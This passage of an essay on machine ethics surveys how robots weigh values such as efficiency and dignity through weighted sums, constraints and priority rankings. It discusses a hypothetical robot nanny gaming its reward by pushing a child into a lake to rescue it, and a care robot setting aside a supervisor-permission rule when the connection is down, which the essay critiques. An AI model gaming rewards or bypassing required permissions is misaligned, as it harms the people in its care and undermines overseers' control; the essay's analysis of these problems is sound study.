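| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

With the first set of weights, asking scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.83, and Walter asks. The second set gives dignity 0.2 less weight and efficiency 0.2 more, and Walter helps without asking.

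If prosocial concern keeps its weight of 0.2, then wE = 0.8 − wD, so helping scores 1 − 0.8wD and asking scores 0.8 + 0.1wD. The two are equal when wD = 2/9, or about 0.22, and above that asking scores higher. Doing nothing never wins, though a designer might have assumed that enough weight on dignity would make Walter leave Oscar alone. Even if dignity takes all of the remaining 0.8, doing nothing scores 0.84 and asking scores 0.88.

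Changing the weight on dignity also has very uneven effects. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.22 to 0.23 lifts Oscar's dignity score from 0.2 to 0.9. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, similarly note that doubling the reward for power production need not double the power produced. They call the usual way of setting such numbers "semi-blind", because an engineer adjusts them until the system's behaviour looks acceptable, without seeing most of the alternatives. They cite the case of a clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study combined the two aims in a single reward and got acceptable results, but a later study tried several ways of combining them and found some that worked better.

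Hayes and colleagues also object that this procedure lets engineers make decisions that should belong to others. In their reservoir example, a government should decide how much flood risk to accept in return for electricity. On the football field, Oscar and his employer presumably have a better claim than Walter's programmer to decide how many minutes Oscar's pride is worth.

### No common unit

Suppose a second programmer scores dignity from 0 to 10 and changes nothing else. The dignity scores become 2, 9 and 10. With the second set of weights, helping now scores 1.10, asking 1.62 and doing nothing 1.25, so Walter asks first, even though nobody's view of Oscar has changed. The programmer could restore the old result by cutting the weight on dignity to 0.01, because the effect of a weight depends on the scale it applies to.

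Analysts who advise governments often face this problem. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes the same weighted sum, usually with scores from 0 to 100, and notes that the limits of the scale are arbitrary. It warns against asking people how important each criterion is, because they may give safety a very high weight even when the options hardly differ in safety. The guide instead recommends "swing weighting", in which people compare how much it matters to move from worst to best on each criterion. Walter's supervisor would therefore ask whether it matters more to move Oscar from his most humiliating afternoon to his proudest or to move the team from its slowest finish to its quickest, rather than whether dignity matters more than speed in general.

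The robot's choice depends on which afternoons set the worst and best ends of each scale. With weights of 0.57, 0.23 and 0.2 and the scores in the table, asking scores 0.823 and helping scores 0.816. If the designer stretches each scale so that the worst of Walter's three options scores 0 and the best scores 1, the same weights put helping ahead, at 0.770 to 0.758. Swing weighting avoids this problem because the supervisor would have to set the weights again for the new scales.

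Even efficiency, which has natural units, has to be converted into value. In the guide's example of an emergency call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. People can draw a similar curve for minutes on the football field. Oscar's self-respect has no natural unit, so the horizontal axis would have to show a proxy, such as his answers to a questionnaire or his tone of voice.

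Swing weighting makes the numbers consistent with what the supervisor would accept, but it does not show that the supervisor is right. Another supervisor may give different answers. Wilson and colleagues argue that designers can often find utilities that reproduce human decisions, but that the assignments are often fairly arbitrary. They include in this criticism a model that two of them had built.

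### Weights that change with the situation

Walter's priorities vary from one afternoon to the next, so weights that suit one afternoon may not suit another. Wilson and colleagues doubt that anyone could define utilities for these priorities that are valid in every scenario.

Some of this variation belongs in the scores, not the weights. If nobody has booked the field, leaving a few balls on the grass harms no one, so doing nothing should score as well on prosocial concern as helping. The designer can keep the weights fixed and have the robot look up the booking. But this works only for facts the designer thought to include. If the designer left out Oscar's recent return from an injury, for example, situations with the same scores will seem to need different weights.

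Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, let a robot's priorities change with its surroundings. They rank the objectives instead of weighting them, partly because weights take a lot of tuning. In their example, a car's objectives are to arrive soon, keep pedestrians safe and avoid rough ground. Travel time comes first on a highway, but pedestrian safety comes first in a busy part of town. If the robot isn't given the context for a place, it infers it from a few expert demonstrations.

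Changing priorities along the way can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose Walter puts efficiency first when it is far from Oscar and dignity first when it is close to him. It sets off towards an orange ball at Oscar's feet, turns back as it gets near, then sets off again. Rustagi and colleagues' program checks for such loops by testing whether the robot can reach its goal from every state. If the robot cannot, the program revises the plan for the least important context involved and, if necessary, for more important ones.

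This solves the technical problem, but people still have to choose the priorities for each context. In the car example, the ranking for a construction zone puts avoiding uneven ground ahead of pedestrian safety, which many people would want to dispute, especially those who work there.

### Values that depend on one another

Adding the terms also assumes that each value contributes independently of the others. Suppose Walter compares two options that are equally good for the next team. The term wP·P(a) is the same for both, so it drops out of the comparison. Walter's choice between saving time and sparing Oscar's feelings therefore cannot depend on how well the next team fares.

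A supervisor asked how many minutes Oscar's pride is worth may sensibly reply that it depends on whether the other team is already standing on the touchline. The Government Analysis Function treats "it depends" as a warning sign. A weighted sum is valid only under mutual preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. When this condition fails, the Government Analysis Function suggests redefining the criteria, which is usually simpler than replacing the sum.

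A designer could instead add a term such as wDP·D(a)·P(a), so that dignity counts for more when the next team is well served. But each pair of values would need its own weight. Three values would need three of these weights, and the eight values Abbo and colleagues found in the literature on social robots would need 28.

Another kind of dependence is easier to handle. Wilson and colleagues' account of how the afternoon might go suggests that the remaining priorities depend on one another, although they describe these priorities as mostly independent. If Walter helps and the next team arrives on time, Oscar is glad that they finished but a little sad not to have done his share alone. If the next team arrives late, he thinks the help was unnecessary and regrets it. If Walter doesn't help, Oscar is embarrassed if the next team arrives on time and finds balls on the grass, but proud if he finishes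 before they arrive.

So a single dignity score of 0.2 for helping is too crude. The designer should give Oscar's dignity a separate score for each outcome and multiply each score by that outcome's probability, as in any expected utility calculation. This requires more estimates, but the designer can still add dignity to the other values.

Adding values together can also count the same thing twice. In the table, the efficiency and prosocial concern scores rise and fall together because both depend largely on clearing the field quickly. With the first set of weights, promptness therefore gets up to 0.7 of the total weight, although the designer may believe that efficiency gets only half.

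### When energy outweighs a wounded person

Practical factors such as energy use can also distort the sum. Scheutz imagines a robot that can either carry a severely wounded person to hospital or call for help and wait. Suppose carrying has a moral value of 10, waiting has a moral value of 6, and the robot subtracts the energy each action uses. Waiting uses no energy. If carrying uses 3 units, it wins by 7 to 6. If the road is longer and carrying uses 5 units, waiting wins by 6 to 5, even though the person is just as badly hurt.

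Scheutz thinks that no energy cost should stop the robot from helping directly when waiting could mean the person's death. The designer could make energy count for less in an emergency, but then the costs would need moral adjustment, which the designer had added moral values to the calculation to avoid. Scheutz leaves open how to combine moral and non-moral costs, and suggests that the right combination may differ between situations.

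An obvious reply is to give the moral term a much larger weight. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) shows that this can work when the robot's choices form a Markov decision process. The robot learns two values for each action, one for ordinary reward and one for compliance with a set of norms. It multiplies the second by a weight w and adds the two. A policy assigns an action to each state. If at least one ethical policy exists, some w makes every policy that maximises the sum ethically optimal. In the example of the wounded person, the moral values differ by 4, so if the robot can never use more than 100 units of energy, any weight above 25 will make it carry the person.

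That is a good answer to the claim that energy must always be able to outweigh morality. But it assumes that the designer knows the most energy the robot could use, and it gives no guarantee when no ethical policy exists. The same large weight also applies to trivial matters. If a slight embarrassment to a bystander has a moral value of −1, the robot will use up to 25 units of energy to avoid it, a quarter of its maximum. Energy may also have moral importance, since a robot can't help anyone if its battery runs out on the way to the hospital.

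For public spending, the Government Analysis Function avoids the problem by leaving money out of the weighted sum. Officials first calculate the benefits of each option, then compare them with the costs. This gives people a final chance to notice if they are about to make a serious decision because of a small saving. A robot that has to act within seconds usually lacks this stage.

### Credit for a rescue

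A utility function can also go wrong by ignoring who caused the problem. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that gets a high utility for saving a child from a lake and only a small negative utility while the child is in the water. If the robot is confident that it can rescue the child, it can gain by pushing the child in. They assign 0.5 to the rescued state and −0.2 to the state with the child in the water. If the child starts in the water, one rescue gives a simple total of 0.3, and pushing the child back in and rescuing it again raises the total to 0.6. If Walter's designer rewarded it for saving Oscar from a late finish, Walter could gain in the same way by first scattering some of Oscar's balls.

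Yun and colleagues therefore give a score to the whole sequence of states. They list nine properties that such a score might have:

- Adding more states never makes up for a loss.
- If adding a stretch of states lowers the score, that stretch does not have a positive score of its own.
- Repeating the same stretch has a smaller effect than the first time.
- States outside the sequence make no difference.
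- Successive gains get smaller.
- Successive losses get larger.
- A sequence of one state scores zero.
- A sequence of one state scores that state's utility.
- Adding a good state never lowers the score, and adding a bad state never raises it.

The seventh and eighth properties contradict each other unless every state has a utility of zero, so no useful function can have all nine.

They then try three functions. The first averages the utilities of the states. The second measures blame by adding up the negative utilities, leaving out the robot's starting state, and dividing by the number of bad states in the sequence, including the first. The third does the same but gives less weight to a bad state each time it recurs. The table shows some of their results for a child who is already in the water.

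| What the robot does | Average | Blame | Blame, with repeats discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the child | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the child, pushes it in, rescues it again | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Goes home | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Rescues the child, pushes it in, goes home | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.13 |

The average gives the robot no reason to avoid pushing the child, whereas both blame functions do, as Yun and colleagues wanted. But the blame functions don't reward the rescue, since a sequence that stops with the child still in the water also scores 0. More strangely, the third function scores rescuing the child, throwing it back and going home (−0.13) above simply going home (−0.15). By the same formula, pushing the child in five times and rescuing it each time scores about −0.048, slightly better than doing so once. These scores are hard to reconcile with Yun and colleagues'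 claim that the function has the first property on the list.

They present these ideas as preliminary and conclude that defining a utility function that leads a robot to the best action is far from trivial. They also mention intention, but none of their three functions takes it into account, so a robot that knocks a child into the water by accident gets the same score as one that does it on purpose.

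Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, measure responsibility by what each agent could have prevented. For example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction and are certain to crash if neither brakes. The first vehicle fails to stop with probability 0.2 when it brakes, and the second with probability 0.6. So the risk of a crash is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both brake, 0.2 if only the first does and 0.6 if only the second does.

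Suppose neither vehicle brakes. To find the first vehicle's share of responsibility, Mu and Najib calculate how much its failure to brake adds to the risk. That failure adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if the second vehicle brakes and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it does not, so the first vehicle's share is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second vehicle 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the two could have avoided. The first vehicle bears more responsibility because its brakes work better. By similar reasoning, a fast robot like Walter would bear more responsibility than a slow one for leaving the field in a mess.

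Each vehicle can then choose its actions by weighing its expected reward against its share of responsibility. This method penalises an agent only for harm that somebody could have avoided, so it is more selective than counting bad states. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Someone still has to decide how many seconds of travel time a given share of responsibility is worth.

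### Keeping the scores apart

Many of these difficulties come from adding unlike things, so some researchers don't add them. In multi-objective planning, each option has a vector, a list with one score for each value. Helping unasked scores (1.0, 0.2, 1.0) and asking scores (0.8, 0.9, 0.8). *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends vectors because they keep ethical trade-offs explicit. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) reports that machine ethics researchers use multi-objective models to assign ethical values to states of the world.

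The planner can discard an option only if another dominates it, which means being at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Suppose Walter could also help while announcing over a loudspeaker that Oscar is behind, and this option scores (1.0, 0.1, 0.9). Helping quietly dominates it, so the planner discards it. The planner returns all the options that no other option dominates, called the Pareto front.

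Checking for dominance avoids the problem of units, at least when each option has one known result, because it uses only the order of the scores on each value. Scoring dignity from 0 to 10, or stretching one part of the scale, doesn't change which options dominate.

The front can also contain options that no weighted sum would select. Suppose Walter could collect the stray orange balls into a pile near Oscar and leave him to put them in the bin, with scores of (0.88, 0.5, 0.88). No other option dominates this one, because it is faster than asking and kinder to Oscar than helping unasked. But if Walter helped unasked on 40 per cent of afternoons and asked on the other 60 per cent, his average scores would be (0.88, 0.62, 0.88), at least as good as the pile on every value. The mixture's weighted sum is the average of the weighted sums for helping and asking, so at least one of those two must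 score as well as the mixture. Whatever the weights, either helping or asking will therefore beat the pile.

Somebody could reasonably prefer an option that no weighted sum would rank first. For example, a supervisor might require a dignity score of at least 0.5 and then want the fastest option that meets it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine owner who can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it suits different clients, even though no prices for the two minerals would make it the most profitable.

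The loss seems less serious if Walter may choose at random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find all the Pareto-optimal policies when policies may include chance, but can miss some otherwise. The 40–60 mixture does better than the pile on average, but on any given afternoon Walter either asks Oscar or takes over. Wilson and colleagues argue that a robot that sometimes asks and sometimes just helps would earn less trust than a consistent one. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where patients would probably object to a random choice of treatment.

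Separate scores also make a robot's choices easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a household robot why it ran into a vase. A robot with a single utility can reply only that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.451. With separate scores, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then object that the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, in which case its predictions need correcting, or that the vase was worth the risk, in which case its priorities do.

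The planner does not choose an action. Helping, asking, doing nothing and making a pile all survive the test for dominance, so Walter is left with every option except the loudspeaker. Adding more values generally leaves more options, because an option needs to be best on only one value to survive. Roijers and colleagues accept that somebody has to reduce the vector to a single judgement before the robot acts, though perhaps only in their head. They argue that people find it easier to choose among real alternatives than to set weights for hypothetical ones. For instance, a committee planning a railway may be unable to put a price on a spoiled view but able to choose between two routes.

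That is an advantage when there is a committee and it has time to meet. Walter's supervisor could choose an option for each likely kind of afternoon before the season starts. If something unexpected happens on the field, Walter could present the options to Oscar, but asking him first is already one of the options.

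## Replacing trade-offs with constraints and priorities

Even when efficiency, dignity and prosocial concern are scored separately, someone has to choose among Walter's options, and that usually means giving up some of one value to get more of another. Many philosophers think some values should never be traded in this way. A designer who agrees can treat those values as constraints, which rule out any action that violates them, whatever its utility. Alternatively, the designer can give them lexicographic priority, so that lower values count only when the higher ones are tied.

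### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant drew the classic contrast between price and dignity in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it, and dignity if nothing could. Kant thought that persons have dignity, in the sense of equal human worth, because they can govern themselves by moral law. On his view, a designer who tries to work out how many minutes dignity is worth has misunderstood what dignity is.

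Kant's point doesn't fully settle the case of Walter and Oscar, because Walter's help endangers Oscar's feeling of being respected, and people often trade away a little of that feeling, for example when they put up with blunt criticism to get a job done sooner. The point would apply more directly if Walter could clear the field faster by lying to Oscar about how much work was left.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a person's right defeats the ordinary argument that violating it would make the community as a whole better off. Scheutz cites Dworkin for the view that a robot should never compare killing a person with other options by utility. Dworkin himself was less strict, and allowed that a government might override a person's right in order to protect other people's rights or prevent a catastrophe.

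Other philosophers argue that some goods are incommensurable, or have no common measure. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz tests for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose a supervisor cannot say whether it is better for the team to finish ten minutes early or for Oscar to do his whole share himself. If the two options were equal, finishing eleven minutes early would be better than Oscar doing his share. If the supervisor still cannot say which is better, the original options were not equal, and no pair of utilities fits the supervisor's judgement. Critics reply that the supervisor may simply be unsure, or that "better" is vague.

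Even if dignity and time are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, it does not follow that dignity always takes priority. Raz's remarks on friendship come closer to supporting a constraint. He thought that refusing to put a price on a friend's company is part of being a friend, so someone who would sell that company is not a friend.

Psychologists have found that many people talk about certain values this way. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) used the term "protected values" for those that people say they would not trade for any benefit. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. A robot might therefore offend Oscar by calculating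 what his pride is worth, even if it then did what he wanted.

But Baron and Leshner (2000) found that many people relaxed their refusals when they had to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely. So these studies give designers reason to doubt that a weighted sum describes how people think about dignity, but they do not show that people would want a robot to follow an absolute rule.

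### The problem of small risks

Almost any action has some chance of harming or offending someone. A constraint that forbids every action with any chance of humiliating Oscar would prevent Walter from crossing the field, speaking to Oscar or standing still, since some people would find it rude to stand and watch.

Lexicographic priority always leaves the robot at least one option, but that option can be a bad one. Suppose one route has a 0.0010 chance of hurting a bystander, and another has a 0.0011 chance but saves an hour. If safety comes first, the robot must take the slower route. Efficiency would matter only if the two risks were exactly equal, which they almost never are. In the earlier table of Walter's options, doing nothing scored 1.0 for Oscar's felt dignity and asking scored 0.9. If dignity has strict priority, that difference of 0.1 means Walter does nothing and the next team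 finds the field covered in balls.

Small risks add up, which is a problem for the obvious repair of ignoring risks below some threshold. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) pointed this out in an article on absolutist moral theories. Two actions may each fall below the threshold even though doing both would exceed it. If a robot may take any action with less than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, it may take a hundred actions with a 0.9 per cent chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does serious harm is about 60 per cent. The designer could apply the limit to a whole day instead, but would then have to justify choosing a day and decide how the robot should divide its allowance between the morning and the afternoon.

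### Filtering out forbidden actions

The simplest mechanism is a filter. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle describe one that they added to DIARC, a control system for robots. DIARC carries out scripts, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal. The filter adds a set of impermissible actions to each script. If the next action is in the set, the program looks for a permissible substitute, which may mean asking the planner for a new plan. If there is no substitute and the robot has a moral reasoner, the program uses it to judge whether obeying the prohibition would be worse than breaking it. The script fails unless the reasoner recommends an override.

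The designer can also list forbidden states, such as a patient being dehydrated, which is easier than listing every action that might lead to them. But the robot must then check whether each state it aims for implies a forbidden one, and Scheutz and Malle warn that this reasoning might never finish.

A filter can leave the robot with nothing to do. Scheutz considers forbidding inaction where standing by would be wrong, and having the robot choose the permissible action with the highest utility. If shouting at Oscar would save two minutes, the robot would rule it out without weighing the time saved against the insult.

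The mediator for Parkinson's patients was developed from Ronald Arkin's governor for military robots, which similarly combines a filter with a calculation. The robot may fire only if doing so breaks no prohibition and the rules of engagement require it. The program then looks for the weapon and firing position that would achieve the military aim with the least harm to civilians. Humanitarian law also forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians in relation to the military advantage. That rule is a constraint, but applying it requires weighing that harm against the advantage.

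*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) defines three tests that a planner can apply to whole plans. Every action and every fact in the planning models has a number, and a negative number makes it morally bad. A plan passes the deontological test if it contains no bad action. It passes the do-no-harm test if no bad fact that holds at the end is an effect of one of its actions. It passes the utilitarian test if no reachable state has a higher total than the plan's final state.

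They try the tests on the trolley problem, in which a train will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. Neither pulling the lever nor refraining is marked as bad in itself, so both pass the deontological test. Only refraining passes the do-no-harm test, and only pulling passes the utilitarian one.

The deontological and do-no-harm tests depend only on the sign of each numerical value, while a weighted sum also depends on its size. If the designer changes a bad action's value from −1 to −1,000, the same plans pass. The designer therefore has to decide which things are bad, but not how bad they are.

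However, the do-no-harm test checks only the facts that hold when the plan ends, so the robot nanny that pushes a child into a lake and then rescues the child would pass. To prevent this, the designer would have to mark pushing as a bad action and apply the deontological test as well.

### The blood-delivery robot

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) ranks values instead of using them as filters. In its example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds people blocking its way. It can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys them. Near the operating theatre, the horn is also dangerous. The robot's most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its next is never to annoy anyone. It also has two goals, to reach its destination and to do so without delay.

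A setting called the morality level fixes where the goals come in the ranking.

| Morality level | Order of priority | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No danger, no annoyance, goals | Asks | Asks |
| 2 | No danger, goals, no annoyance | Sounds the horn | Asks |

At level 3, both plans are safe, so the robot chooses the less annoying one, which is to ask. For an urgent delivery, the hospital can switch the robot to level 2, and it sounds the horn. At level 1, the robot would put the goals before safety, so Grandi and colleagues recommend limiting it to levels 2 and 3.

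The robot's choices are easy to explain, because the choice between two plans always depends on one value or one group of equally ranked values. Comparing two plans is quick, but checking whether any plan satisfies every value is as hard as classical planning, which can be very difficult for a computer.

The ranking works on values that a plan either satisfies or does not, and Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suited to values that come in degrees. For example, it counts a brief toot and a long blast as annoying without distinguishing between them. Oscar's felt dignity also comes in degrees, so the designer would have to replace it with a threshold such as "Oscar's confidence never falls below 4 out of 7", and would have to choose the 4 without help from the ranking.

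In the example, an urgent delivery presumably means that a patient needs the blood, but the robot treats delay as a failure to reach its goal, not as a danger. Near the theatre, it will therefore ask politely and wait, even if the patient is bleeding to death. The designer could add the patient's survival to the top level, but this might conflict with avoiding the danger from the horn, and the designer would then have to rank the two.

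### Deriving a weight from a priority

A robot that learns by reinforcement, adjusting its behaviour to get more reward, usually needs a single reward to maximise. Ethical embedding creates one without requiring anyone to decide how much weight ethics should have against the task. The designer gives each policy a task score and an ethics score, and decides that ethics comes first. The method then finds the smallest weight on the ethics score that gives the most ethical policy the highest combined score. Here is an example with invented scores.

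| Policy | Task score | Ethical score |
|---|---|---|
| Work fast and ignore Oscar | 10 | 0 |
| Avoid insulting Oscar | 8 | 3 |
| Avoid insulting him and leave him his share | 5 | 4 |

With a weight of *w*, the third policy beats the second if 5 + 4*w* > 8 + 3*w*, which means *w* must be greater than 3. It beats the first if *w* is greater than 1.25, so any weight above 3 is enough for it to beat both.

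Unlike the weights in Walter's sum, this weight follows from the ranking and the scores, so nobody had to judge that one unit of ethics is worth three units of work. If the designer multiplies all the task scores by ten, the smallest weight rises to 30 and the robot behaves as before.

But small risks are still a problem because they can require a very large weight. If the second policy had an ethical score of 3.999, the weight would have to exceed 3,000 to make the robot give up three units of work for the last 0.001. Like the earlier guarantee for large weights, this one requires a fully ethical policy. If there is none, the designer must decide how many good deeds make up for a broken norm. A fully ethical policy avoids that question because it breaks no norm and also does the most good.

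*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, extends the idea to several moral values. They test it on a self-driving vehicle that must respect safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own task). They report that the vehicle's learned behaviour depends on how they order these values. Their method can derive the weights, but people still have to supply the order.

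### What MoralityGym measures

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also turns rankings into weights, but uses them to judge how well a robot has behaved. The benchmark contains 98 small simulated worlds, most of them variations on the trolley problem. A robot earns reward for reaching its goal quickly, and the program separately records which norms the robot breaks. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. To find each higher weight, Rosen and colleagues add up all the weights below it, add 1 and divide the total by the smallest difference they consider significant, for example 0.01. With that value, three norms would have weights of 1, 200 and 20,200.

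In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the robot does nothing. The robot can divert it onto a track where it will kill three, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. One ranking puts avoiding personal harm, such as pushing someone, above minimising deaths, and the other reverses them. Their formula gives these scores out of 1:

| Action | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm first | Minimising deaths first |
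|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, letting two more people die lowers the robot's score by only 0.002. The order is right, but anyone who reads 0.995 as nearly perfect behaviour will be badly misled.

The "smallest significant difference" also works as a hidden exchange rate. Suppose one policy raises the chance of pushing someone by 0.1 percentage points but saves two more of the five people on average. The first norm counts against it by 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 and the second counts in its favour by 0.4, so the lower-priority norm decides the choice. This sensibly stops tiny risks from deciding everything, but somebody had to set the smallest significant difference at 0.01, and a small enough value would have reversed the result.

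Rosen and colleagues compared four learning methods with a robot that acted at random. The best method in all 14 reported combinations of scenario and ranking subtracted a penalty for broken norms from the task reward. A method that limited the total penalty usually came second. So a weighted sum did better than a constraint, although this constraint did not protect each norm separately.

In one scenario where the robot could sacrifice itself, the penalty method scored 0.996 and a robot trained only on the task scored 0.192. A robot that acted at random scored 0.955, which suggests that a high score in this scenario takes little moral skill. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent tragic dilemmas, where the conflicting norms have equal force.

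### Keeping to a limit every time

A robot can respect a limit on average and still break it badly on some days. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies this in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. Without any ethical training, the program killed at least one harmless animal in 95 per cent of episodes, or runs of the game.

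They then trained a program whose points counted only while it stayed within a limit of one killing per episode. Each killing also subtracted one point. An episode with 34 points was worth 34 with no killings, about 32.9 with one, and about −1.9 with two. A fixed penalty per killing cannot produce this pattern, because it would subtract the same amount for the second killing as for the first.

Singh and colleagues compared this program with one that used a fixed penalty and another that adjusted its penalty to keep the average number of killings within a limit. All three earned similar scores, averaging between 34.2 and 35.3 points. But the fixed-penalty program killed more than one animal in 13.8 per cent of episodes, the adjusting program in 1.3 per cent and the budget program in 0.4 per cent. A second task limited how much wood a program could cut and allowed one violation. The budget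 program exceeded that allowance in 10 per cent of episodes and the adjusting program in 55 per cent.

These results come from one game and three training runs per method, but the reasoning behind them applies well to dignity. If a care robot humiliates one patient and treats nineteen others considerately, its average is good, but that does not make up for the harm to the first patient. The budget still has to be justified. Few people would accept a care robot that is allowed one humiliation per day, yet a budget of zero brings back the problem of small risks.

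### When moral theories disagree

So far the designer has known which values come first. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, consider a designer who has to satisfy several moral theories and may be unsure how to rank them. Their example is an old puzzle about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but she has not given him permission to take it and may need it herself.

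The program evaluates policies in hindsight from each possible outcome. A policy is open to criticism in an outcome if another policy could have led to a better outcome and there was already reason to expect that other policy to do better. The program chooses the policy with the least total criticism, weighting the criticism in each outcome by that outcome's probability.

In the simplest version, Hal either takes the insulin at once or waits for two hours, with a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour. If he takes it, both people live with probability 0.6, exactly one dies with probability 0.3 and both die with probability 0.1. If each death counts as −10, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and taking the insulin has one of −5. Under a theory that counts only deaths, Hal would be open to criticism for waiting if he died, which has a probability of 0.84. He would not be open to criticism for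 taking the insulin, even if both people died, because taking it had the higher expected utility.

Kolker and colleagues then ran a longer version with different rankings. When Hal's life and Carla's had equal rank, the program took the insulin, with a criticism score of 0.109. Adding a rule against stealing raised the score to 0.237 but did not change the decision. When Hal's life came first, any chance of saving him justified the risk to Carla. When Carla's life came first, Hal had to stay at home because no benefit to him could justify any risk to her. The criticism score was zero in both cases because criticism based on a lower-ranked theory does not count against an action favored by a higher-ranked one, so a zero score shows only that the program followed the ranking.

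*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) suggests giving each moral theory a proportional say in the decision instead of ranking the theories. Kolker and colleagues describe the result as a voting system, in which each theory has a limited budget of votes and a share that reflects how strongly the designer believes it. This avoids comparing one theory's utilities directly with another's. But the shares are free parameters too, and the article acknowledges that impossibility results about voting may limit any such method.

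### Learning which reasons come first

A designer may find it easier to correct a robot's mistakes than to write out a full ranking of its priorities in advance. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes a robot that learns its priorities from such corrections. The robot must carry a parcel over a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, where the robot could knock them off, and sometimes fall into the dangerous water below.

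The robot's reasons take the form of default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. For example, if someone is in the water, the robot ought to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it ought not to push them in. The robot starts without these rules. If it walks past a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to help, and it adds the rule. The judge can also tell it which rule takes priority when it cannot follow both. A filter can then enforce the ban on pushing, while the robot learns by practice how to carry out a rescue.

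In the first experiments, the robot learned the rules and acted on them. The judge was another program with its own rules, so the experiments show that a robot can learn a ranking from consistent feedback, but not that human judges would give such feedback. The thesis also discusses the objection that this kind of reasoning neglects consequences and their probabilities. A robot that ranks rescue first might push one person off the bridge to reach another in the water. The thesis calls this arguably sound reasoning. Kant would have disagreed, and so would many other people, especially if the rescue was unlikely to succeed.

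### Pain relief without permission

Scheutz's care robot faces a situation in which every option breaks a rule. The robot looks after a person who can hardly move, and who is in excruciating pain and asks for medicine. It has a duty to keep the person's pain as low as possible, but it must also consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine, and the connection is down. The robot knows that the medicine would be harmless.

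Scheutz and Malle put the conflict into deontic logic, the logic of obligation:

- If the robot does not have permission, it ought not to give the medicine.
- If the person is in pain, it ought to give the medicine.

Both conditions hold, so the robot ought to give the medicine and ought not to. Scheutz and Malle suggest resolving this conflict with the principle, associated with Kant, that "ought implies can". The robot cannot get permission, so it has no duty to get it. They then let the robot also drop the ban on giving medicine without permission, and explain its reasoning to the supervisor later.

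The last step does not follow. The robot cannot reach the supervisor, but it can easily obey the ban by leaving the medicine in the cupboard. It needs a further reason to set the ban aside. Otherwise, a robot could ignore any requirement for permission whenever it could not reach the person who grants it. One such reason is that the ban exists to prevent harmful doses and this dose is harmless. That is a good reason here, but it depends on the purpose of the rule and on the robot being right about the medicine.

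The filter in DIARC also fails to resolve the conflict between getting permission and relieving pain. If giving medicine without permission is forbidden but leaving someone in pain is not, the robot looks for a substitute, perhaps helping the person into a more comfortable position. If nothing works and the robot has no moral reasoner, the script fails and the person stays in pain. If both are forbidden, the robot has no permitted option. Scheutz rejects falling back on the robot's ordinary utilities, which may leave out moral harm.

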